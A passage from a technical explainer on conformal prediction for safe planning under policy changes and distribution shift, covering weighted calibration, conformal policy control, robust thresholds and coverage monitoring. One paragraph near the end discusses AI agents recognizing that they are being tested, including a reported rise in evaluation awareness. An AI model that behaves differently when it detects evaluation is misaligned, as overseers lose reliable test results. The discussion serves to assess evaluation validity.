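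The second test used three simulated racing cars. One car's old policy acted randomly 20% of the time, and its new policies did so 30% to 70% of the time. At 70%, ordinary conformal prediction covered 93.0% of paths, while MA-COPP covered 95.5% using a threshold 10% larger. Calibrating directly on the new policy gave 94.2%, slightly below the 95% target, so differences of one percentage point may be sampling error. The test was also easy, because the predictions spanned only four steps and MA-COPP searched with the true simulator instead of a learned model.

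### Any joint distribution, if it is known

Weighted exchangeability covers independent rollouts from different distributions. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, show that the same argument works for any joint distribution with a density f, whatever the dependence between the data points. Given the n + 1 values without their order, the probability that value i came last is

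(sum of f over all orderings that end in i)/(sum of f over all orderings).

Using these probabilities as weights in the conformal rule gives coverage of at least 1 − α.

In the example of the calm or crowded street, suppose an engineer knows that two of three successive steps were calm and one was crowded, but not their order. The sequences with the crowded step first or last each have probability 0.00891, and the sequence with it in the middle has probability 0.00081. Given what the engineer knows, the probability that the crowded step came last is therefore 0.00891/0.01863, or 48%, instead of the one third that exchangeability implies. A threshold that uses these weights has valid coverage without any mixing or correction term.

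But this calculation used the street's transition probabilities, and an engineer who knew the full joint distribution would hardly need conformal prediction. There are also too many orderings to compute with, since 99 calibration scores and one deployment score can be ordered in 100 factorial ways, which is a 158-digit number. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They conclude that assumptions such as exchangeability matter because they let the unknown parts of f cancel, which makes the weights computable.

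In some feedback loops, the unknown parts of the joint density do cancel. Suppose a test team's software picks each new scenario at random, favouring those where its current model predicts trouble. Every result changes the model, so each choice depends on all earlier results, and the data are neither independent nor exchangeable. The joint density is the product of the probabilities of choosing each scenario given the past and the probabilities of each outcome given its scenario. The software computed the former itself. The latter are unknown, but they cancel because the distribution of outcomes given the scenario stays the same throughout. If a test driver chose the scenarios by intuition, the selection probabilities would be unknown too.

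The remaining sums are still large. If there are 32 independent cases to start, the fifth chosen case requires summing about 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or 52 million, terms. Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights using only the last d choices. With d = 2, the count drops to 36 × 37 = 1,332, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

In tests by Prinster and colleagues, software repeatedly chose which fluorescent protein to measure next, favouring those it predicted would glow brightly. With d = 2, coverage stayed on target for all five steps tested, while methods that ignored some or all of the feedback fell below target. With a neural network and d = 3 or 4, coverage held for ten steps, though some intervals were infinite. They took the infinite intervals as a sign that the software was shifting its choices too aggressively towards unfamiliar proteins. In another experiment, limiting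 how far the choices could shift kept the intervals finite and maintained coverage.

All these guarantees require the engineer to fix the selection rule or policy without using the resulting threshold. They no longer hold if the planner uses the threshold, or if the engineer deploys whichever candidate policy has the smallest weighted threshold. Choosing a policy this way is like tuning a score on the calibration data, which invalidates an ordinary threshold.

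### Conformal policy control

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address this selection problem by calibrating how far the new policy may depart from the old one. The engineer has a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π₁ that may be unsafe. The loss can be any number between 0 and B, such as 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise. A number β controls the mixture of the two policies:

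π_β(action) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(action) and β × π₀(action).

So β caps how much likelier than under π₀ an action can be before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. For small β, the result is the safe policy, and for large β it is the optimized one. The procedure for choosing β has four steps:

1. Record actions and losses under π₀, and set some of them aside for calibration.
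2. Start with a very small β. Weight each calibration loss by the ratio of π_β to π₀ for its action, and compute the weighted average loss. Include one imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, B.
3. If this average is at most α, raise β slightly and repeat.
4. At the first β where the average exceeds α, stop and use the previous value.

The search moves upwards from the safe end because the average loss may rise, fall and rise again as β grows, whereas earlier methods of this kind assumed that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A search from the aggressive end could stop at a value that looks acceptable by luck, with worse values just below it.

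Suppose a car yields with probability 0.9 under the safe policy π₀ and 0.3 under the optimized policy π₁, and otherwise goes. In 1,000 calibration rollouts under π₀, the car yields 900 times, with 18 failures, and goes 100 times, with 20 failures. The safe policy therefore fails in 3.8% of rollouts, and the optimized policy would fail in about 14.6%, above the permitted 10%. The search stops at β = 2.2, where the car goes 42% of the time, and the car never has to try the optimized policy on the road to find this limit. To run the resulting policy, the car draws a proposal from π₁. It always accepts a proposal to yield, and accepts a proposal to go with probability 2.2 × 0.1/0.7 = 0.31. If it rejects the proposal, it draws again.

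The guarantee for the deployed policy is

average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how sensitive β is to the data. It is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If ε is 0.01, a 10% limit becomes 10.9%. This term pays for choosing β on the same data that justify it.

The theorem assumes exact weights, but after several rounds of updates, the calibration data come from several policies, each of which depends on earlier data, and computing exact weights again means summing over all orderings. Prinster and colleagues therefore approximate the past policies by a single mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. Their experiments test this approximate method.

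In one experiment, software chose which data points to label to improve a predictor, using data on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare. It was allowed to choose points marked as infeasible at a rate of at most 20%. It stayed within this limit while the predictor improved, and in some cases the predictor ended up more accurate than without the limit.

In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of biomolecular design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. Limits on this share above 60% slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These results show that the method can steer a policy towards a chosen limit, but limits of 20% or 60% are much too high for a vehicle, and the constraints were artificial.

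The stricter the limit, the less the new policy can differ from the old one. With 1,000 calibration cases and B = 1, the imaginary case alone uses up the whole tolerance at α = 0.1 once the largest weight exceeds 111, even if the safe policy never failed. At α = 0.001, this happens once the largest weight exceeds 1, so the new policy can't differ from the old one.

Weights are harder to limit over long rollouts. The language model can discard a complete sequence before anyone tests it, so β can limit the weight of the whole sequence, but a car can't discard a rollout it has already driven. The engineer can treat a complete plan as one action, but if the car reacts at every step, the rollout's weight is a product over the steps. To keep that product below 111 over 20 steps, each action can be at most about 27% likelier, on average, than under the old policy.

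Prinster and colleagues also note that the guarantee is marginal, and that it requires computable action probabilities and situations that keep the same distribution.

### Safety measured against the old policy

Sometimes a new policy need only avoid doing much worse than the old one would have done in the same case. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, give the example of a trial in which a new blood pressure drug must work nearly as well as the standard treatment for each patient. Nobody observes how a patient on the new drug would have responded to the standard one, so the method uses conformal prediction to put an upper bound on that response. If the earlier data came from another treatment policy, the method weights them by the ratio of treatment probabilities.

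The bound can be wrong with probability ε, which uses up part of the permitted violation rate α. The target violation rate in the search for new treatments must therefore be at most (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With α = 5% and ε = 1%, this limit is about 4%. If the requirement involves four such bounds, the limit is about 1%.

In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and a set of film ratings, the method stayed below its permitted violation rate. When the bounds were wide compared with the permitted difference, it often returned to the standard choice. This is safe if the standard choice is safe, but the method may then find little improvement. When Avery and colleagues deliberately gave the method inaccurate weights, the loss of coverage grew with the inaccuracy. Their safety theorem assumes that the weights are always correct, including that any change in the patients is detected and corrected for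 immediately.

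## When deployment conditions differ from calibration conditions

An engineer can compute exact weights for a change of policy because both policies' action probabilities are known. The corresponding probabilities for traffic, weather and pedestrian behavior are unknown, so if these change between calibration and deployment, the engineer can keep a guarantee only by assuming something about the change, such as which conditions may become more common, how fast they drift or how far the scores can move.

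The policy stays fixed here, so any shift comes from the environment. A car calibrated in summer may drive in winter, a delivery robot may get new users, and a simulator may have the wrong friction for wet roads.

### Small shifts at small failure rates

For a given distance, the total variation bound subtracts the same number of percentage points from every target. Some applications can tolerate the drop from 90% to 85% in the earlier example, where the distance was 0.05. But a distance of 0.001 can double an allowed failure rate of 0.1%. The table shows how high the failure rate can rise.

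| Allowed failure rate | Distance 0.001 | Distance 0.01 | Distance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.1% | 11% | 15% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Calibration data cannot rule out small shifts between test and deployment conditions. Suppose one deployment run in 1,000 meets black ice, and the car exceeds its error bound on all of those runs. Even 1,000 calibration rollouts drawn from deployment conditions would include no black ice with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer who finds no black ice in the log therefore can't tell whether it was absent by chance or never occurs at the test site. If it was absent by chance, the rollouts are exchangeable with deployment runs and the marginal guarantee holds. If it never occurs at the test site, the failure rate in deployment can be nearly twice the allowed 0.1%, because the black ice failures add to those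 the guarantee already permits.

Measuring the distance also takes many rollouts. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample's distribution is likely to be from the true one, it takes about 1.8 million rollouts to estimate a whole score distribution to within 0.001 with 95% confidence. An engineer who could record that many deployment rollouts would do better to count the misses, since 2,995 rollouts without a miss certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% at the same confidence.

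### Changes in the mix of known conditions

Some shifts only change how often the conditions seen in calibration occur. Suppose it rains in 20% of calibration rollouts and 40% of deployment rollouts. As in the earlier weather example, scores are uniform between 0 and 1 metre in dry weather and between 1 and 2 metres in rain. The 90th percentile in calibration is 1.5 metres. That threshold covers every dry rollout and half of the rainy ones, so coverage in deployment is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

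If the engineer knows both frequencies, the weighting method for old policies works here too. Rainy rollouts get a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and dry ones a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which raises the threshold to about 1.75 metres.

Often the engineer knows only a rough limit on the change. If no kind of rollout is more than c times as common in deployment as in calibration, then no event, including a miss, is more than c times as likely, so the miss rate is at most cα. In the rain example, c is 2, so this bound is 20%, which equals the true rate. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the additive bound is 30%. At α = 0.001, the same shift gives a bound of 0.2% by the first method and 20.1% by the additive one.

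*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* proves a related upper bound of α/(1 − e) on the miss rate when a share e of the calibration data comes from irrelevant sources and the deployment data are clean. With e = 0.1, an allowed miss rate of 0.1% becomes 0.11%. The guarantee is much weaker in the reverse case, where deployment contains something that calibration lacks, because c is then infinite and only the additive bound remains.

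It is therefore safer to record too many difficult runs than too few. Suppose a team expects snow in 0% to 10% of deployment runs and makes 10% of its calibration runs in snow. Snow is then no more common in deployment than in calibration, and other weather is at most 1/0.9 = 1.11 times as common. The miss rate stays below 1.11α for any snow frequency in that range. The drawback is that the tube is wider than necessary in a mild winter.

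A team that cannot put any bound on how often each condition will occur can calibrate separately in each condition and use the largest threshold. That threshold gives at least 1 − α coverage in every condition, and so in every mixture of conditions. But the condition with the largest threshold then determines the size of the tube in all the others.

All these methods assume that rain in deployment is like rain in calibration. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change, for example because more runs start in rain. In a *concept shift*, the same inputs lead to different outcomes, for example because pedestrians have started looking at their phones while crossing. Xu and colleagues show that weighting can remove the part of the difference between score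 distributions that comes from covariate shift, but not the part that comes from concept shift. On one of their data sets, traffic speeds in Seattle, weighting made the difference larger.

### Gradual drift

If conditions change slowly, recent rollouts resemble the next one more than old rollouts do. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* uses this by giving each calibration rollout a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the deployment rollout a weight of 1. The threshold then follows from the same weighted rule as for rollouts from an old policy, but these weights express trust and don't have to match any probability ratio. The engineer has to fix them before seeing the scores, for instance by the age of each rollout. Coverage is then at least

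1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the list of scores as it stands and the same list with the i-th and the deployment rollout swapped. The proof has four steps.

1. Call a position in the list high if its score exceeds the weighted 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 scores. In any list, the high positions carry at most a share α of the weight.
2. Pick a position at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and swap its rollout with the deployment rollout. If the tube missed the deployment rollout, the position it moves to is high. (This step is the reason no weight may exceed 1.)
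3. Undoing the swap at position i changes the probability that this position is high by at most dᵢ.
4. Without the swap, the random position is high with probability at most α. The miss rate is therefore at most α plus the weighted average of the dᵢ.

For independent rollouts, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of rollout i and the deployment rollout, because swapping the two rollouts changes two places in the list. So if the distribution changes only once, between calibration and deployment, the simple transfer bound is about twice as tight as the weighted bound. The weighted bound helps when some calibration rollouts are closer to deployment than others.

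Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε = 0.0001 per rollout, so a rollout from 100 runs ago is at most 0.01 away. If the latest rollout has weight ρ < 1, the one before it ρ², and so on, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). The table gives the exact sums for 1,000 rollouts.

| ρ | Coverage loss at most | Effective sample size | Smallest α with a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 10.0 points | 1,000 | 0.001 |
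| 0.995 | 3.9 points | 394 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 points | 199 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 points | 39 | 0.05 |

With ρ = 0.99, an engineer who needs 90% coverage can calibrate at 92%. However, the weighting reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 rollouts to about 199, so the coverage of the computed threshold varies roughly twice as much between calibration sets. Keeping only the latest 199 rollouts, with equal weights, gives almost the same coverage loss and the same effective sample size.

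The last column shows how limited this method is at the low miss rates that safety requires. A small ρ makes the threshold infinite at low α, and a large ρ brings back the error from drift. At ε = 0.0001, no choice of ρ guarantees a miss rate below about 2.8%. A window of the latest 100 rollouts does slightly better, guaranteeing about 2%, with 1% from the finite sample and 1% from drift. To guarantee 0.1% with a window of recent rollouts, the distribution could move by only about one part in four million per rollout.

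If conditions changed suddenly k rollouts ago and have been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 37 percentage points after 100 rollouts and takes about 460 rollouts to fall to one point.

The paper tested ρ = 0.99 with full conformal prediction on simulated data in which the relation between inputs and outcome drifted over 2,000 steps. The target coverage was 90%. Ordinary calibration covered 83.8%, while weighted calibration covered 88.8% with intervals 15% wider. Refitting the predictor with more weight on recent data raised coverage to 90.7% and gave narrower intervals than weighted calibration alone, so improving the predictor also helps correct for drift.

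On 2.5 years of Australian electricity data, coverage was 85.2% with ordinary calibration and 89.0% with weighted calibration. Shuffling the same data raised ordinary calibration's coverage to 89.9%, which suggests that the order of the data caused the earlier shortfall. If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights reduce precision but not coverage.

### Calibrating for the worst nearby distribution

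*Robust conformal prediction* replaces the unknown deployment distribution with the set of all distributions within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. The threshold has to meet the target for the worst distribution in that set.

One useful set of possible deployment conditions allows two kinds of change at once. When each deployment rollout is paired with one from the calibration conditions, the deployment score is at most h metres higher in most pairs and can take any value in the remaining share r. The adjusted threshold follows in three steps.

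1. If a deployment score exceeds q + h, then either its pair is one of the exceptions or the calibration score in the pair exceeds q.
2. The probability of a deployment score above q + h is therefore at most r plus the probability of a calibration score above q.
3. If q is the calibration score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + r)⌉, the second probability is at most α − r on average, and the total is at most α.

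So the engineer calibrates at the stricter level α − r and then adds h. With n = 99, α = 0.1, r = 0.03 and h = 0.2 metres, the threshold is the 93rd smallest score plus 0.2 metres.

This set uses the *Lévy–Prokhorov distance*. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction of this kind from earlier work by Aolaritei and colleagues, whose formula takes the next rank up (the 94th in the example). With h = 0, the set contains every distribution within total variation distance r, and solving the transfer bound for α gives the same correction. With r = 0, the set allows only score movements of up to h metres, and the distance is the *∞-Wasserstein distance*, the largest movement of any score under the best pairing.

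The threshold grows by the same 0.2 metres at every α, but r has to be smaller than α, and a finite threshold needs at least 1/(α − r) − 1 rollouts. At a safety level of α = 0.001, with r = 0.0005, that is 1,999 rollouts. If r is 0.001 or more at that level, no finite tube is enough, because the worst distribution in the set places a fraction r of scores beyond any limit.

*f-divergences* compare how likely each rollout is under the two distributions. Total variation is one of them, and another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over deployment rollouts. If the failure rate is a in calibration and the divergence is at most R, the deployment failure rate z must satisfy

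z ln(z/a) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − a)) ≤ R.

For a 10% target and R = 0.01, solving this for a gives 6.3%, so the engineer uses the 93.7th percentile, apart from a small correction for the finite sample. A KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.07, and a bound based only on that distance would require the 97th percentile. The KL bound is less conservative because the divergence grows quickly when a rare event becomes common. But the divergence is infinite if deployment contains anything that is impossible in calibration, so the bound can't cover a new kind of road user. Even a small radius has a large effect at low failure rates. At R = 0.01, a failure rate of 0.1% in calibration can rise to 0.8% in deployment, and keeping the deployment rate at 0.1% would take about 60 million calibration rollouts.

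*Wasserstein distances* come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. They measure how far scores move, so a small change in every score counts as a small shift, even when total variation is 1. The 1-Wasserstein distance W is the average movement. Xu and colleagues use the bound

coverage gap ≤ √(2LW),

where L is the largest density of the calibration scores. If L is 1 per metre and scores move by an average of 1 centimetre, the gap can be 14 points.

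An average shift of 1 centimetre can cause this loss if the 14% of scores just below the threshold all move just above it. Those scores move 7 centimetres on average, which is 1 centimetre averaged over all scores. By the same formula, limiting the loss to 0.1 percentage points would require an average shift of at most half a micrometre. Scores are usually sparse near an extreme percentile, so a bound that used the density there would give a smaller worst-case loss.

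We can also get h and r from the average movement W. At most a share W/h of scores can move by more than h, so we can set r to W/h. If W is 1 centimetre and h is 0.2 metres, r is 0.05, and the threshold for 90% coverage is the 95th percentile plus 0.2 metres. For 99.9% coverage, r would have to be below 0.001, so h would have to exceed 10 metres.

| Distance | What the radius limits | Example radius | Threshold for 90% coverage |
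|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Share of rollouts that may be entirely new | 0.03 | 93rd percentile |
| KL divergence | How much more common existing kinds of rollout become | 0.01 | 93.7th percentile |
| ∞-Wasserstein | Largest movement of any score | 0.2 m | 90th percentile + 0.2 m |
| 1-Wasserstein | Average movement of scores | 0.01 m | 95th percentile + 0.2 m |
| Lévy–Prokhorov | Movement of most scores, and the share of exceptions | 0.2 m and 0.03 | 93rd percentile + 0.2 m |

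The table omits small finite-sample corrections. Its rows describe shifts of different sizes, so having the lowest threshold is not a reason to prefer a distance.

Someone has to supply the radius, and who can do so depends on the choice of distance. A traffic planner might estimate what share of trips will involve a new type of scooter, which is a total variation radius. A tyre specialist might argue that wet roads add at most 0.2 metres to any prediction error, which is an ∞-Wasserstein radius. Few people have intuitions about KL divergence, so its radius usually comes from deployment samples or from convention. The 1-Wasserstein distance is easy to estimate from two samples of scores, but one of them must come from deployment. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know the radius without prior knowledge, and mention treating it as a tuning parameter, which makes the controller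 more cautious but does not provide a 90% guarantee.

### Planning with generated scores

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the radius small by bringing the calibration data closer to deployment. In their February 2026 study, a car measures one feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density, and a neural network generates calibration scores to match. The robust correction then has to cover only the network's errors, instead of the whole difference between calibration and deployment conditions.

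They tested this in ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid each other. A car drives along a two-lane corridor with two other agents, one of which comes towards it in the same lane. In the original calibration data, both agents stay in their lanes. In ten shifted environments, they move slightly faster and head towards the middle of the corridor, or across it in the later environments. The observable feature is the agents' average sideways speed over a short period at the start.

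The network is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples. Rahaman and colleagues trained it on prediction errors from five of the ten environments and held back the other five. Each score is the largest scaled error over both agents, all planning times and all steps ahead. They compared four ways to set the threshold, with a 90% target:

- *Case 0* uses the original calibration data only, as in the 2023 planner by Lindemann and colleagues.
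- *Case 1* uses generated scores for the observed sideways speed, with no correction.
- *Case 2* adds an ∞-Wasserstein correction with a radius estimated from test data.
- *Case 3* adds a correction with a radius from a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error.

Rahaman and colleagues ran each case with a planner that plans once at the start and with one that replans at every step. They plot the coverage and collision results without giving exact rates. With a single plan, Case 0 led to frequent safety violations, and Case 1 still led to some. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. Cases 2 and 3 reached the 90% coverage target in all ten environments, with almost no safety violations.

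As the failures in Case 1 show, a generator's scores can come from the wrong distribution. Generating more scores can make the finite-sample error negligible, but only the radius protects against this mismatch.

The radius is weakly supported in both corrected cases. Case 2 estimates it using data from the environment in question, but an engineer with enough of that data could calibrate on it directly. For an environment without data, Rahaman and colleagues propose pooling data from the most similar known environments, which assumes that conditions change smoothly between them. The test suited this assumption, because four of the five held-back environments lie between environments used in training and the fifth lies just outside.

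The proof in Case 3 has a gap. Its bound limits the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square movement, but the correction treats the bound as a limit on the largest movement. A 2-Wasserstein distance of 0.1 metres allows 4% of scores to rise by 0.5 metres, and adding 0.1 metres to the threshold does not cover them. The good results are therefore evidence that the margin was large enough in this simulation, but the proof does not establish the 90% guarantee.

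Speed may also be a problem. Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without generated scores and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but half a second is four times the simulation's 125-millisecond step. They leave the case where agents react to the car's changed plans to future work, so the method covers only external shift.

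### Reducing the gap with data from several conditions

Xu and colleagues train the predictor to be less sensitive to shifts. They assume that the deployment distribution is an unknown mixture of several training distributions, such as different regions or periods. The mixture matters little if the predictor's scores are distributed similarly in all of them, so during training they penalize the 1-Wasserstein distance between its weighted calibration scores and its scores in each training distribution.

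They tested the method on six data sets covering aircraft noise, traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics. The coverage gap fell to an average of 3.2% across coverage targets from 10% to 90%. Taking the worst case over the training distributions kept the coverage guarantee, but the new method's prediction sets were 37% smaller on average. The penalty makes the predictor less accurate, so the new method's sets were larger than those from ordinary calibration.

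A 3.2% gap is small enough for many forecasts but far too large when the allowed failure rate is 0.1%. It is also an average that counts overcoverage and undercoverage alike, so it does not limit the loss at any one target.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* describes a way to use deployment data without known outcomes. In image classification, for example, the new images are unlabelled, but the classifier can compute a score for every possible label, and the true label's score must lie between the smallest and largest of these. The method uses such limits to bound the coverage gap averaged over all coverage targets, then chooses weights for the old calibration images that make the bound small. In practice, a pair of tighter limits worked better, although they are not guaranteed to enclose the true score distribution.

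The main tests used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new conditions. The table gives the better variant's results for a 90% target. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from camera traps, and ImageNet-C ordinary photographs with added noise, blur or fog.

| Test images | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction | Average labels per set, before and after |
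|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 79.6% | 88.2% | 24 and 46 |
| ImageNet-C, mildest level | 78.7% | 94.8% | 3 and 29 |
| ImageNet-C, most severe level | 29.8% | 84.0% | 3 and 266 |

At the most severe level, the corrected sets contain about a quarter of the 1,000 possible labels. Their size is mostly due to the classifier, since even weights based on the true outcomes needed 339 labels for 89.7% coverage. Results at this level also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points. The authors warn that the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, so they advise checking for shift first.

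Applying this to the car would be harder because a classifier has a finite list of possible labels, whereas a pedestrian can take infinitely many paths, and the largest possible score may be too large to give a useful limit.

### Simulators and recognizable tests

The number of real runs limits the guarantee a team can support for deployment, even if the team calibrates a 99.9% threshold on 100,000 simulated rollouts. Suppose the team records 99 real runs and replays each one in the simulator, with the same start and the same pedestrian intentions. For each pair, it subtracts the simulated score from the real one. Let h be the 95th smallest of these differences. A new difference exceeds h with probability at most 5%, so adding h to a 95% threshold from the simulator gives at least 90% coverage in reality.

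But the same 99 real scores would have given a 90% threshold directly. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 real runs or an assumption about the simulator's largest error, no matter how many simulated rollouts there are. Simulated rollouts are still useful for training the predictor and choosing the score, because neither affects the validity of the real calibration.

AI agents can also make tests differ from real use by recognizing that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. This is a reason to doubt exchangeability, but it does not measure a loss of coverage, because an agent that recognizes a test may still behave as it would in real use and produce the same scores. If the agent recognized 20.6% of the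 calibration tests and treated the rest like real use, recognition could change at most that share of the scores, and a nominal 90% guarantee would still support 69.4% coverage. An agent may also recognize tests without showing it, which would make the true share higher and the guarantee weaker.

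## Monitoring and recalibrating after deployment

Before deployment, an engineer has to assume how far conditions will differ from those during calibration. Once the system is in use, the engineer can measure the effect of any shift by counting how often the pedestrian leaves the tube, and either raise an alarm when this happens too often or let the threshold adjust automatically.

### Testing whether coverage is too low

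Suppose the engineer calibrated a 90% threshold on 1,000 successive steps of a drive. Over the next 1,000 steps, the pedestrian was inside the tube 850 times, so the *realized coverage* is 85%. Some shortfall can arise by chance even if nothing has changed. If the scores were independent, the standard error of realized coverage would be

√(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 1.34 percentage points.

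One of the two fractions accounts for random variation in the calibration steps and the other for random variation in the test steps. The shortfall of 5 points is 3.7 standard errors, and one at least that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 10,000 such tests.

But the steps of one drive are dependent, and their misses come in clusters. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive a standard error that allows for this. They prove a central limit theorem for stationary runs whose dependence fades quickly enough. With n calibration steps and m test steps, realized coverage is approximately normal around the target, with standard error

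σ√(1/n + 1/m).

Here σ² is the variance of a single hit-or-miss outcome plus its covariances with the outcomes at all other steps. If dependence makes σ² five times its independent value of 0.09, the standard error is 3 points and the shortfall is only 1.7 standard errors. On the calm or crowded street, with a threshold of 1 metre, σ² is 19 times its independent value, so the standard error is 5.8 points and a result of 85% is unremarkable.

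The engineer can estimate σ by dividing the calibration steps into blocks and computing the coverage in each. With ten blocks of 100 steps, independent outcomes would give block coverages with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the observed standard deviation is 6.7 points, σ² is about (6.7/3)² ≈ 5 times as large as it would be under independence.

A shortfall of 1.7 standard errors is borderline. It exceeds 1.64, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level based on the normal distribution. But ten blocks give only a rough estimate of σ, and the correction that Zhai and colleagues recommend for few blocks raises the cut-off to 1.93, which the shortfall doesn't reach. In their simulations with 512 calibration and 512 test steps, two-sided tests with the normal cut-off raised false alarms in 10.5% and 12.9% of cases for two kinds of time series, instead of the intended 5%. The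 correction reduced these rates to 4.8% and 6.2%. Tests that ignored dependence raised false alarms in 16% and 32% of cases, even with more than 500,000 steps.

The normal approximation can fail completely if a process has *long memory*, meaning correlations between distant steps shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. In the most extreme case that Zhai and colleagues simulated, ten times as much data reduced the uncertainty by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 3.2 for independent scores. With about a million calibration steps and a million test steps, the middle 95% of realized coverages still ranged from 84.3% to 94.0%, although nothing was wrong. A test based on the normal approximation, with a standard correction for dependence, raised false alarms in 28% of cases with 4,096 steps and in 44% with a million.

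For such processes, Zhai and colleagues use *block sampling*, which calibrates on a short window of the calibration log and measures coverage on the next one. It uses the results from many such pairs to judge the real shortfall. This reduced the false alarm rate to 5.7% with a million steps, but the rate was still 13.9% with 4,096. On hourly electricity demand in New England, realized coverage was 91.2% against a target of 90%. A test that assumed exchangeability rejected the target, while block sampling did not.

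Failing to reject 90% coverage does not confirm it. If the standard error is 3 points and true coverage is 87%, a one-sided test at the 5% level misses the problem about three times in four. The test also assumes stationary data and a fixed predictor, and its 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the engineer runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. A team that runs independent tests at the 5% level every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

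### Betting against exchangeability

A *conformal test martingale* allows the engineer to check after every rollout without inflating the false-alarm rate. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that coverage has fallen below 90%. Each miss doubles the gambler's wealth, and each covered rollout multiplies it by 8/9. If the miss probability is 10%, the expected factor is

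0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches c units to at most 1/c. An engineer who raises an alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitoring lasts.

In the general version, the gambler bets on the *conformal p-value*, the share of all scores so far that are at least as large as the new one, with a small random adjustment for ties. If the rollouts are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Any non-negative payout that averages one over this range is a fair bet, and the gambler may change bets in response to past p-values. The p-values are independent only if every new score joins the comparison set. If the engineer keeps using the same 99 calibration scores and they happen to be low, all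 later p-values tend to be too small, and the gambler can make large gains without any shift.

Suppose coverage drops to 80% as soon as monitoring starts. The gambler's wealth then grows by about 4.5% per rollout and reaches 100 units after roughly 100 rollouts. If the drop comes after 1,000 rollouts at the target coverage, the wealth has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁶ units, and reaching 100 units takes more than 900 further rollouts.

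The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids this by staking a new unit at every rollout and raising an alarm when the total reaches c. Under exchangeability, the total grows by one unit per rollout on average, so the average time to a false alarm is at least c rollouts. This guarantee is weaker because false alarms will eventually happen.

### Alarms that allow for harmless shifts

Coverage does not necessarily drop when exchangeability fails. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its patients become younger, the data are no longer exchangeable, but younger patients' risk is easier to predict, so an alarm is unnecessary.

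WATCH weights the p-values the way weighted conformal prediction weights scores. A neural network or a simpler classifier estimates how much more common each kind of input has become. The gambler now bets against the narrower claim that these weights are correct and that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed.

In a test on medical expenditure data, the mix of patients changed after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though coverage had risen above the 90% target. It can do this because it also grows when scores become unusually small. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and the weighted prediction intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage.

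Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and counted the cases before an alarm, comparing WATCH with methods that track the miss rate directly. The table gives average delays for weighted predictions. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, and in the last two, the average time to a false alarm is set at 20,000 cases.

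| Data set | Weighted martingale | Miss-rate test | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Miss-rate tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

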